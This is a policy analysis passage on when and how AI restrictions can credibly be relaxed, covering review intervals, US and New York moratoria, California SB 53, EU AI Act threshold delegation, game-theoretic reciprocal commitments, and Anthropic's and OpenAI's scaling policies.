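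Most importantly, delay hurt almost everybody in England, whereas the whaling ban affected only a few countries and the Swiss ban few farmers. People had booked weddings and nightclubs had hired staff for June 21, so the government had to explain itself and name a new date. This makes the English case weaker evidence for its design than it looks, since a government so eager to reopen would probably have done so fairly soon under almost any plan. It does show that a date can put pressure on an authority even when the authority is free to miss it for a good reason.

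Few people would notice a missed review date for a small developer's unreleased AI model, so a sunset clause would be worth more to that developer than a promise of review.

### How often to review an AI restriction

Five years is too long between reviews of most AI restrictions. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, it falls by a factor of nearly 3 in one year and about 180 in five. After five years, a restriction on models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would fail to cover many models as capable as those it was written for.

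Long intervals between reviews prolong unnecessary restrictions, even if every review reaches the right answer. If the danger passes at a random moment between reviews, the restriction outlasts it by half an interval on average. That is two and a half years with five-year reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. For a model that rivals may match within a year, even an annual review could come too late.

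Very frequent reviews are risky, because each one is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a restriction should stay in force for three years, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending it. The chance of at least one such mistake is 14 per cent with annual reviews and 46 per cent with quarterly reviews. The difference would be smaller if the same people looked at much the same evidence each time, but an authority that reviews often should still loosen restrictions in small, reversible steps.

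England's plan suggests that a better interval would be the time the evidence takes to arrive, plus time for notice. For the flaw-finding model, reviewing progress on patches more than once a quarter would be mostly wasted effort, because maintainers by convention get about 90 days to fix a flaw. Testers can check a new classifier much sooner. In June, Anthropic trained one and had it examined within 18 days.

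An authority can also promise a review whenever a certain event occurs, such as the developer passing its required trials or a rival releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. A newly discovered bypass should also trigger a review, which might tighten the restriction. A rival's release is a safer trigger for a review than for Karnofsky's escape clause, because the authority could still conclude that a second unsafe model would make matters worse.

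Reviews triggered by events need a deadline, and the developer needs the right to request a review. Otherwise, officials can avoid the review by never deciding whether the event has occurred. In return, the authority could refuse requests that contain no new evidence. A scheduled review is still a useful backstop because some important changes, such as a gradual improvement in defences, may never produce an identifiable event.

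### Bills that would end a moratorium

Few of the recent American proposals to restrict AI would give developers a date or a condition they could meet. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Leicht discussed, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of results. Under these laws, the government would have to approve AI products before their release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centres would have to create union jobs and could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. One of the laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium.

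The moratorium formally has a termination condition, but the condition adds almost nothing to Congress's ordinary power. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any item on the list, or keep it after meeting all of them. A company that wants to build a data centre can do nothing to satisfy the condition except lobby. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on data centres, but nobody would have to reconsider the moratorium in response.

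The US Senate (2026) referred the bill to its commerce committee on March 25. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the House version, introduced on June 24, went to two committees and was still there in late August.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a second bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency "is up and running" and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models. This condition is more definite because people can see whether an agency exists and has issued rules. But it again depends on officials finishing their work, as the suspension of gain-of-function funding did, and the summary gives no deadline. A president could prolong the pause by leaving agency posts empty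 or end it quickly with weak rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Two bills from 2025 use time limits differently. S. 2938, in the US Senate, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress. The deadline applies only to the recommendation, which Congress could ignore. The US House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) would impose a "temporary moratorium" on certain state laws that restrict AI. The moratorium's expiry would allow restrictions to return rather than end them.

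### New York's two moratoria

New York offers a direct comparison between a fixed date and a condition. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* puts the threshold at a peak load of 20 megawatts. The aim was to protect the electricity grid, water supplies and household bills, so neither the bill nor what followed depends on how dangerous AI models are.

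Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it at the time. On July 14, she issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits only for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul said this would take "up to one year", according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. But Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) finds no hard deadline for the review, and Davis Polk tells clients that their applications are on hold indefinitely.

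The legislature's version is therefore stricter about who has to stop but clearer about when they can start again. Hochul's order could end sooner, if the department works fast, or much later. Its one advantage is that the pause should not end before officials know what damage data centres do. A combination would be better for developers: the pause could end when the department files its statement or after a year, whichever comes first, with one short extension if the department publishes its reasons for being late.

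An expiry date would not rule out a longer pause, since legislators can pass another moratorium. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that had proposed three years, was already asking for a longer pause on the day Hochul signed the order. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the legislature's bill was on its way to her desk in early December. According to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026), Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April, and legislators in at least a dozen more states have proposed their own.

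### California's yearly reassessment

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with no end date. The department must then recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

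Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains why the law's definitions need review. A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than a fixed amount of computing power to train it. Unless this threshold is updated, more models will exceed it as computing improves and investment grows, and the law may come to cover developers it was not meant for. A dangerous model could also fall outside the law if a more efficient developer built it with less computing power than the threshold.

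The yearly interval is reasonable for a law that mostly requires disclosure, since a small developer covered by accident faces paperwork rather than a ban. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature, which has no duty to reply, so even a well-argued case for raising the threshold could be ignored while the law came to cover more developers. California's nuclear law has a stronger mechanism, because the Energy Commission's finding takes effect unless a chamber rejects it. The EU AI Act also goes further than SB 53, because it schedules reviews and lets the European Commission change some thresholds itself.

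## Delegated power to change thresholds: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change certain numbers and lists in the law. Legislatures delegate this kind of power mainly because they are slow. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments to the Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council, where national governments vote, followed on June 29. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives July 27 as the day it took effect. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, and legislators hurried to postpone duties due to start on August 2. Without such a deadline, changing one number through legislation could take much longer.

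Another reason to delegate is expertise, since officials who deal with AI developers every week should know better than most legislators what threshold is sensible. But some legislators may have voted for the law only because of where it set the threshold, and delegation lets someone else change it later. This is why delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of an EU law.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

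The AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications.

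The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model, order safeguards, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or have the model taken off the market (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The duties are far milder than a ban, but they limit how a company can release its model.

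Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but developers know it before there is a model whose abilities anyone could test. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers allocate computing power before training starts, so they can tell in advance that a model will exceed the threshold.

Another recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. It sets no deadline, and the Commission decides what is necessary.

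A deadline would make the duty much easier to enforce. In 2015, the EU's General Court ruled in a case brought by Sweden that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline for adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The AI Act sets no deadline for changing the computing threshold, so a government that wanted a new one could not rely on a missed date.

### How a delegated act takes effect

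Article 97 sets the limits on the Commission's power. The Omnibus amended it mainly to add new powers to the list, and left Articles 7, 51, 52 and 112 unchanged.

The Commission's power to change the computing threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

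Each delegated act goes to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and the act can take effect early if both say they won't object. Under the EU's treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. If neither body reaches its majority, the act takes effect.

Counting silence as consent makes the threshold much easier to raise. Suppose the Commission wants to raise it, and that Parliament and the Council are each, independently, equally likely to support the change, oppose it, or fail to reach a majority. An ordinary law needs support from both, so it would pass one time in nine. A delegated act takes effect unless either opposes it, so it would pass four times in nine.

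This advantage exists only once the Commission has acted. If it does nothing, the threshold stays at 10²⁵, and the other institutions can change it only by passing a new law, which the Commission would normally have to propose. Delegation therefore removes two obstacles to relaxation but leaves a third, the Commission's inaction, and developers have no right to demand a decision.

A developer freed by a higher threshold would have some protection against a sudden reversal. Revoking the Commission's power to change the threshold would not restore the old one. The Commission could lower the threshold again, but only through another delegated act, which would normally take at least three months.

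### What raising the threshold would release

Most proposals to change the threshold would raise it to 10²⁶ or leave the new number open. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the Commission to move to 10²⁶ soon. It argued that 10²⁵ was too blunt and would cover models less capable than those the law was meant for.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ in May 2026, over twice as many as before. This second-hand figure doesn't separate out models above 10²⁶, which would stay under the strict rules, so the change would have released only some of the models counted.

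Release would also be partial. The developers would still have the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as a policy on copyright and a public summary of the training data. The Commission could also still designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, but it would generally have to make the case itself, whereas above the threshold the developer must show that its model doesn't belong in the strict category.

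Progress in AI could justify either lowering or raising the threshold, depending on its aim. The threshold dates from 2023. If computing needs halve every eight months, as in Carlsmith's estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at that time about three years later with roughly 4.4 × 10²³. The Commission should lower the threshold to about that number if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, but raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models of the day, because developers now train many more models with more than 10²⁵ operations. A threshold raised to 10²⁶ would be more than 200 times the lowered one.

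The Act's strict category tends to cover the leading models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (copy published by PPC Land, 2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. A model can therefore leave the strict category when others overtake it, even if it is just as capable as before.

Toner's argument about adaptation partly supports this. By the time a model has fallen well behind, the same ability is probably available elsewhere, and defenders have had some time to prepare. But Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to check whether they have used it. A higher threshold could lift the duties on the flaw-finding model while most of the flaws remained unpatched.

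### The dispute over the number

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief national governments on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the question out of its wider reform of digital rules.

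The experts' combination makes sense because it reduces the harm from setting the threshold at the wrong level. A right of rebuttal can exempt harmless models covered by a threshold that is too low, and the Commission can designate dangerous models missed by one that is too high. This works only if both procedures are quick.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the computing threshold among the year's priorities, but put the criteria for systemic risk among the lower-priority items. This order is awkward because, if the Commission raised the threshold, it would need good criteria to decide which of the newly excluded models to designate individually.

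By April 9, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's official text, consolidated as at July 27, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, so enforcement began in August with the original number. A delegated act sent to Parliament and the Council in early December would normally take effect no earlier than March 2027.

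The Commission's reasons for waiting are not clear. Fear of blame would be enough to explain the delay, but there is also a respectable case for caution. Bertuzzi points to the tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Suppose a developer plans a model that will need 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the threshold might move during training, the developer doesn't know whether to hire staff to assess systemic risks.

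However, leaving the question open has the same drawback. A developer that has heard for more than a year that the threshold may rise has a reason to do as little as possible in the meantime. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without committing to a number by announcing when it will decide and giving developers several months' notice of any change.

### Relief for a single model

A developer can also try to get a single model out of the strict category. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject an argument that isn't well enough supported. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

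According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers must base their argument for an exemption on the model's capabilities. This resembles the inability argument in a safety case. A developer could show that it used a great deal of computing power but got a mediocre model, but the developer of the flaw-finding model could hardly get an exemption by pointing to good safeguards. That is reasonable, because the duty is to assess and reduce risks. Good safeguards are a way of fulfilling that duty, so they are a weak reason for an exemption.

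Article 52(5) allows a developer to request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model individually. The developer can apply starting six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

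This leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the presumption puts under the strict rules. Another trains an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴, and the Commission designates it individually. Two years later, both models are far behind the best ones. The second company can ask for a reassessment, but the first has no such right under Article 52. It has to wait for a higher threshold unless the Commission is willing to reconsider informally.

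The difference probably matters little while the main companies covered are leading developers, which replace their models often. It will matter more for smaller companies that keep selling the same model for years. Extending Article 52(5) to every model in the strict category would be a simple fix, and its requirement for new reasons would protect the Commission from repetitive requests.

### Removing a use from the high-risk list

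The Act has a separate category of high-risk AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use, for example in sorting job applications. Annex III lists these uses, and the Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

Article 7, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces in full, sets different tests for adding and removing a use. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove one, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

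A use can fall between these tests. Suppose officials score risk from 0 to 100, the least risky use on the list scores 50, and risk becomes significant at 20. The Commission can't add a use that scores 35, or remove one that is already listed. If better technology then cuts the risk of one listed use from 50 to 35, the Commission still can't remove it. But if the Act means a comparison with the least risky use on the list, the Commission can now add other uses that score 35, which makes the list easier to expand than to shrink.

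The requirement not to reduce overall protection could be even stricter. Read literally, it might block almost any removal, since lifting duties from a system that carries even a small risk leaves people slightly less protected. A more workable reading would also count the protection that other laws provide. If a new employment law protected job applicants as well as the AI Act does, removing recruitment software from the list would leave overall protection unchanged. The word "overall" and the reference to EU law as a whole support this reading.

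Benefits count for little under either reading. The Commission must consider how much good a system does, but a large benefit can't offset a significant remaining risk. In the earlier worked examples, by contrast, relaxing a restriction was worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeded the expected harm.

### Is tightening easier than loosening?

The Act generally favours tightening the rules for high-risk systems over relaxing them, and this is especially clear in Article 6. The article exempts some systems in the listed high-risk areas, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. The Commission must delete an exemption if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It may add an exemption if similar evidence shows that certain systems are harmless, but it is not required to.

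| What the Commission can change | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for high-risk systems | Must delete one if protection requires it | May add one if evidence supports it and overall protection doesn't fall |
| List of high-risk uses | May add a use as risky as those listed | May remove a use if no significant risk remains and overall protection doesn't fall |
| Computing threshold | Must lower it when necessary to reflect the state of the art | Must raise it when necessary to reflect the state of the art |
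| Status of a single model | May designate it at any time | May accept the developer's argument, or reassess a designated model after six months |

The computing threshold is the exception because the Commission must meet the same test to raise or lower it, and doesn't have to show that overall protection will stay the same. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council also have the same three months to object whether an act tightens or loosens the rules.

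The high-risk rules are biased against removal for a good reason, because a stricter test protects people who are unlikely to take part in the decision. A company that sells recruitment software can lobby for relaxation, while applicants the software wrongly rejects may never learn that it was used. But the stricter test also makes the prospect of relaxation less credible. A company that has made its software much safer can't count on the Commission to remove it from the list, and Article 7 gives the company no right to request removal.

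The Omnibus added a provision that works more like a promise to relax. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit certain duties for AI systems in regulated products if the law on those products already protects people at least as well. The limitation may not reduce the AI Act's overall protection. This provision stands out because the Commission "shall" adopt the necessary delegated acts by August 2, 2027. These must specify the systems, the duties and the conditions.

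That date is a year before the duties for these products begin, so manufacturers should know in time which duties they can ignore. If the Commission misses the deadline, somebody could bring a case like the one Sweden won. The Commission still has to judge whether two laws give equivalent protection, and it could meet the deadline with a very narrow act. Even so, companies can plan much more confidently here than they can for the computing threshold.

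### The reviews under Article 112

A legislature that worries about an inactive executive can also require regular reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112* contains several:

| Subject | When |
|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses and list of banned practices | Every year while the Commission has its delegated powers |
| New areas for the high-risk list, transparency rules and supervision | By August 2, 2028, then every four years |
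| The Act as a whole | By August 2, 2029, then every four years |
| Enforcement | By August 2, 2031 |

The yearly review covers both lists but not the computing threshold. The first scheduled review that clearly includes the threshold is the general one in 2029, five years after the Act took effect. California has a yearly review of its threshold, but no agency there can change it. Combining that yearly review with an institution that can change the threshold, as the EU has, would be better than either arrangement alone.

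Some of the reviews also favour tightening. The four-yearly review of the high-risk list covers only whether to extend existing areas or add new ones. The Commission's AI Office must develop a risk evaluation method to guide the reviews, and the Act mentions using this method to include new systems but not to remove existing ones. The yearly review is more open because it covers any need to amend the lists.

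None of these reviews changes the rules by itself. The Commission reports its findings to Parliament and the Council and, if necessary, proposes a new law. Where it has delegated power, it can act on the findings itself, but Article 112 doesn't oblige it to. Legislators did cite the duty to keep the banned practices under review in the preamble to the Omnibus, which added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

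### A condition or a date?

The Omnibus also let legislators choose whether the Act's duties for high-risk systems would begin when a condition was met or on a fixed date. The duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Companies were supposed to have technical standards by then, because a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law.

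The standards were late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own confirmation that standards and other support were ready. The duties would have begun six months after confirmation for the listed uses and twelve months after for regulated products. Without confirmation, they would have begun on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

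Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the final dates. The preamble to the Omnibus explains the delay by saying that standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were late, so starting on time would have raised costs too much. It says the dates allow the necessary time to adapt, and tells the Commission to have support ready on time to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Denmark had argued for definite deadlines in comments that the Council collected in February and March 2026.

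Since the proposal already had final dates, its condition could only have made the duties begin earlier. For the listed uses, that would have required the Commission to give its confirmation before June 2, 2027. With one standard published by October 2026, this was possible but far from certain. Legislators therefore gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for a date companies could plan for.

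The condition also depended on officials finishing documents, a weakness it shared with the suspension of American gain-of-function research. The Commission would have judged whether its own guidance was good enough. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and slow work there could have postponed the companies' own duties. A fixed date gives companies more reason to hurry, because late standards hurt the companies that need them.

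This dispute was about when duties begin. Neither version contained a condition for ending them, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about promises to relax restrictions. It does suggest that legislators may prefer a date to a condition that an executive body judges for itself, even when the condition is closer to what they care about.

But the legislature that set the new dates can also move them. August 2, 2026 was a fixed date too, and the law that moved it took effect six days beforehand. Companies that had bet on a delay were right, and the money others had spent to be ready on time gained them little. Legislators had good reasons for the delay, but the next time standards are late, companies will remember that waiting worked. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real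 and says that Brussels merely gave itself more time. That describes the new dates fairly, but it is less fair to Article 2(13), which could permanently remove some duties.

The postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that companies may keep selling new units of the same model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without ever meeting the new requirements. If it intends the tool for public authorities, it has until August 2, 2030 to comply.

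## Reciprocal if-then commitments between companies and between states

As first proposed, the Omnibus would have tied companies' duties to work that officials had to finish. A company or state can also tie its own restriction to what a rival does. This suits dangers that one party can't reduce much alone, because a rival can take the same business or cause the same accident.

A restriction can be loosened because a rival keeps its promise, as when governments lift sanctions on a country that limits its nuclear programme, or because the rival breaks its promise and so releases everyone else, as in Karnofsky's escape clause. Relief that a rival earns normally comes when the danger has fallen, but an escape clause ends the restriction just as the danger is rising, and it is mainly useful as a threat that nobody should have to carry out.

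### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each promise to hold back a dangerous kind of model as long as the other does. In each period, both decide whether to comply or cheat. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the developers meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3.

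If two developers interact repeatedly, cheating now can lower a developer's later payoffs. Suppose each complies until it sees the other cheat, then cheats forever. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives the next period relative to the current one. Complying forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating now brings 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good if *w* is 0.5 or more.

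If cheating takes two periods to detect, the side that cheats gets a payoff of 5 in each period before the other side responds. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if *w*² is at least 0.5, so *w* must be about 0.71 or more.

| Periods needed to detect cheating | Lowest weight at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The weight a developer gives the next period depends on its patience and on the chance that promises will still matter by then. Suppose a developer would weight the next period at 0.95 if promises were sure to still matter, but sees a one in three chance that somebody first gains a lead so large that they don't. Its weight is then about 0.63. It will comply if rivals would notice cheating within one period, but not if they would need two. Developers who believe the race will end soon are therefore unreliable partners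 for a reciprocal promise.

If developers place enough weight on the future, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

The threat to retaliate must also be believable. In the table, a developer whose rival cheats prefers to cheat too, since 1 is better than 0. But if it thinks a race without restrictions would be a disaster, worth −10 to both, it would rather comply alone, and a rival that knows this can cheat without fear of retaliation. The parties that most fear a race are therefore the least able to threaten one, so they need a penalty they would be willing to impose, such as cutting off a cheat's supply of chips.

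### Small, visible and reversible steps

Dividing a promise into small steps limits what a party can gain by cheating before others respond. If a developer can cheat on only a tenth of its promise at a time, its immediate gain falls from 2 to 0.2, but it still loses 2 in every later period if cooperation collapses. Complying is then the better choice if the developer values each period at more than about 0.09 times the one before, or 0.30 times if detection takes two periods. The victim also loses less, so going first is easier.

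The last step is the weakest because, if both sides know that nothing follows it, neither has a reason to perform it. If they expect it to fail, they may not trust each other to perform the step before it either. It helps if they have other business that will continue afterwards, or if neither knows which step will be the last.

Steps also have to be visible. The slower cheating is detected, the more weight each side must give the next period relative to the current one for the agreement to hold, and false alarms can destroy an agreement that both sides are keeping. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in one period out of 20, an agreement with permanent retaliation lasts only about 20 periods. If the parties instead suspend cooperation for two periods after each report and then resume it, they cooperate about 90 per cent of the time. This milder penalty deters less, however, so the minimum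 weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

Suspending and resuming cooperation requires steps that can be undone. Hosted access to a model therefore suits reciprocal promises much better than published weights.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if a model passed a capability threshold before stricter safeguards were ready, so the condition for resuming was largely within its own control.

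Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act together. The later thresholds called for protections that Anthropic did not expect to achieve alone.

Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Anthropic put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. But governments moved slowly, and the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear,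 and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The policy kept its main commitment, which the changelog described as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

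Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced that promise with a list of steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do and a list of steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the lists widens as models become more capable. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation to the industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even the best-equipped states could not steal or misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports, with no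 guarantee that this will be enough.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that some protections were out of reach. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged in a report that the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought that would go against the policy's intent.

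### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In July, outside reviewers repeated a charge made after the rewrite, that Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind and then withdrew the promise when keeping it began to look expensive.

In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It did so openly, before reaching the highest levels, and explained why. It had also kept the earlier part of the promise, at some disadvantage to itself.

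Even so, the collective action problem existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise to pause, with an exception for that situation like the one in the 2024 footnote. The difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities is a good reason to write better tests, but it doesn't explain why the response to a clear result should depend on rivals.

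So Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, but anyone who had relied on the pause was in the same position as if it had. This is time inconsistency of the kind Kydland and Prescott described. The promise had helped Anthropic recruit staff and influence rivals from 2023 onwards, and most of the burden of keeping it still lay ahead. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but nobody outside the company has to agree. A rule delaying any loosening by, say, a year would have made the original promise more believable, but it would also have reduced the flexibility that Anthropic might badly have needed.

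### What Anthropic makes conditional on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable" model, meaning a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or Anthropic no longer believing that it has a significant lead |
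| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | Matching them |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay is required |

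Under the first commitment, Anthropic may resume either because it has contained the risk or because a competitor is catching up. Only the containment condition concerns safety. The second commitment is fully reciprocal, since Anthropic will be careful if everyone else is.

The appendix requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. The second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If five competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of their safety, the chance that all five do so is only 33 per cent.

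The burden of proof also favours carrying on, because neither delay applies without "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, which keep most of the relevant facts secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. It hopes that competitors will invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow, which would give it evidence to use in applying the second commitment.

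If every developer adopted the same appendix, each would wait for strong evidence that all the others were already being careful, and none would have a reason to go first. Anthropic's list of steps it will take regardless of what others do partly solves this by giving competitors something to respond to.

Anthropic added a safeguard against using rivals as an excuse. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger others already create, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These steps make loosening restrictions more awkward and more visible, but they leave the decision inside the company.

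The policy has kept changing. By Anthropic's account, version 3.1, in April, clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. As of December 2, the newest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, in force since July 8. The summary of changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers capability thresholds, reporting dates, redactions and governance, and doesn't mention the commitments about competitors. But one of the updated thresholds is for automated AI research. Version 3.0 used the same measure to define a highly capable model, so moving the threshold can change when those commitments apply.

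### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

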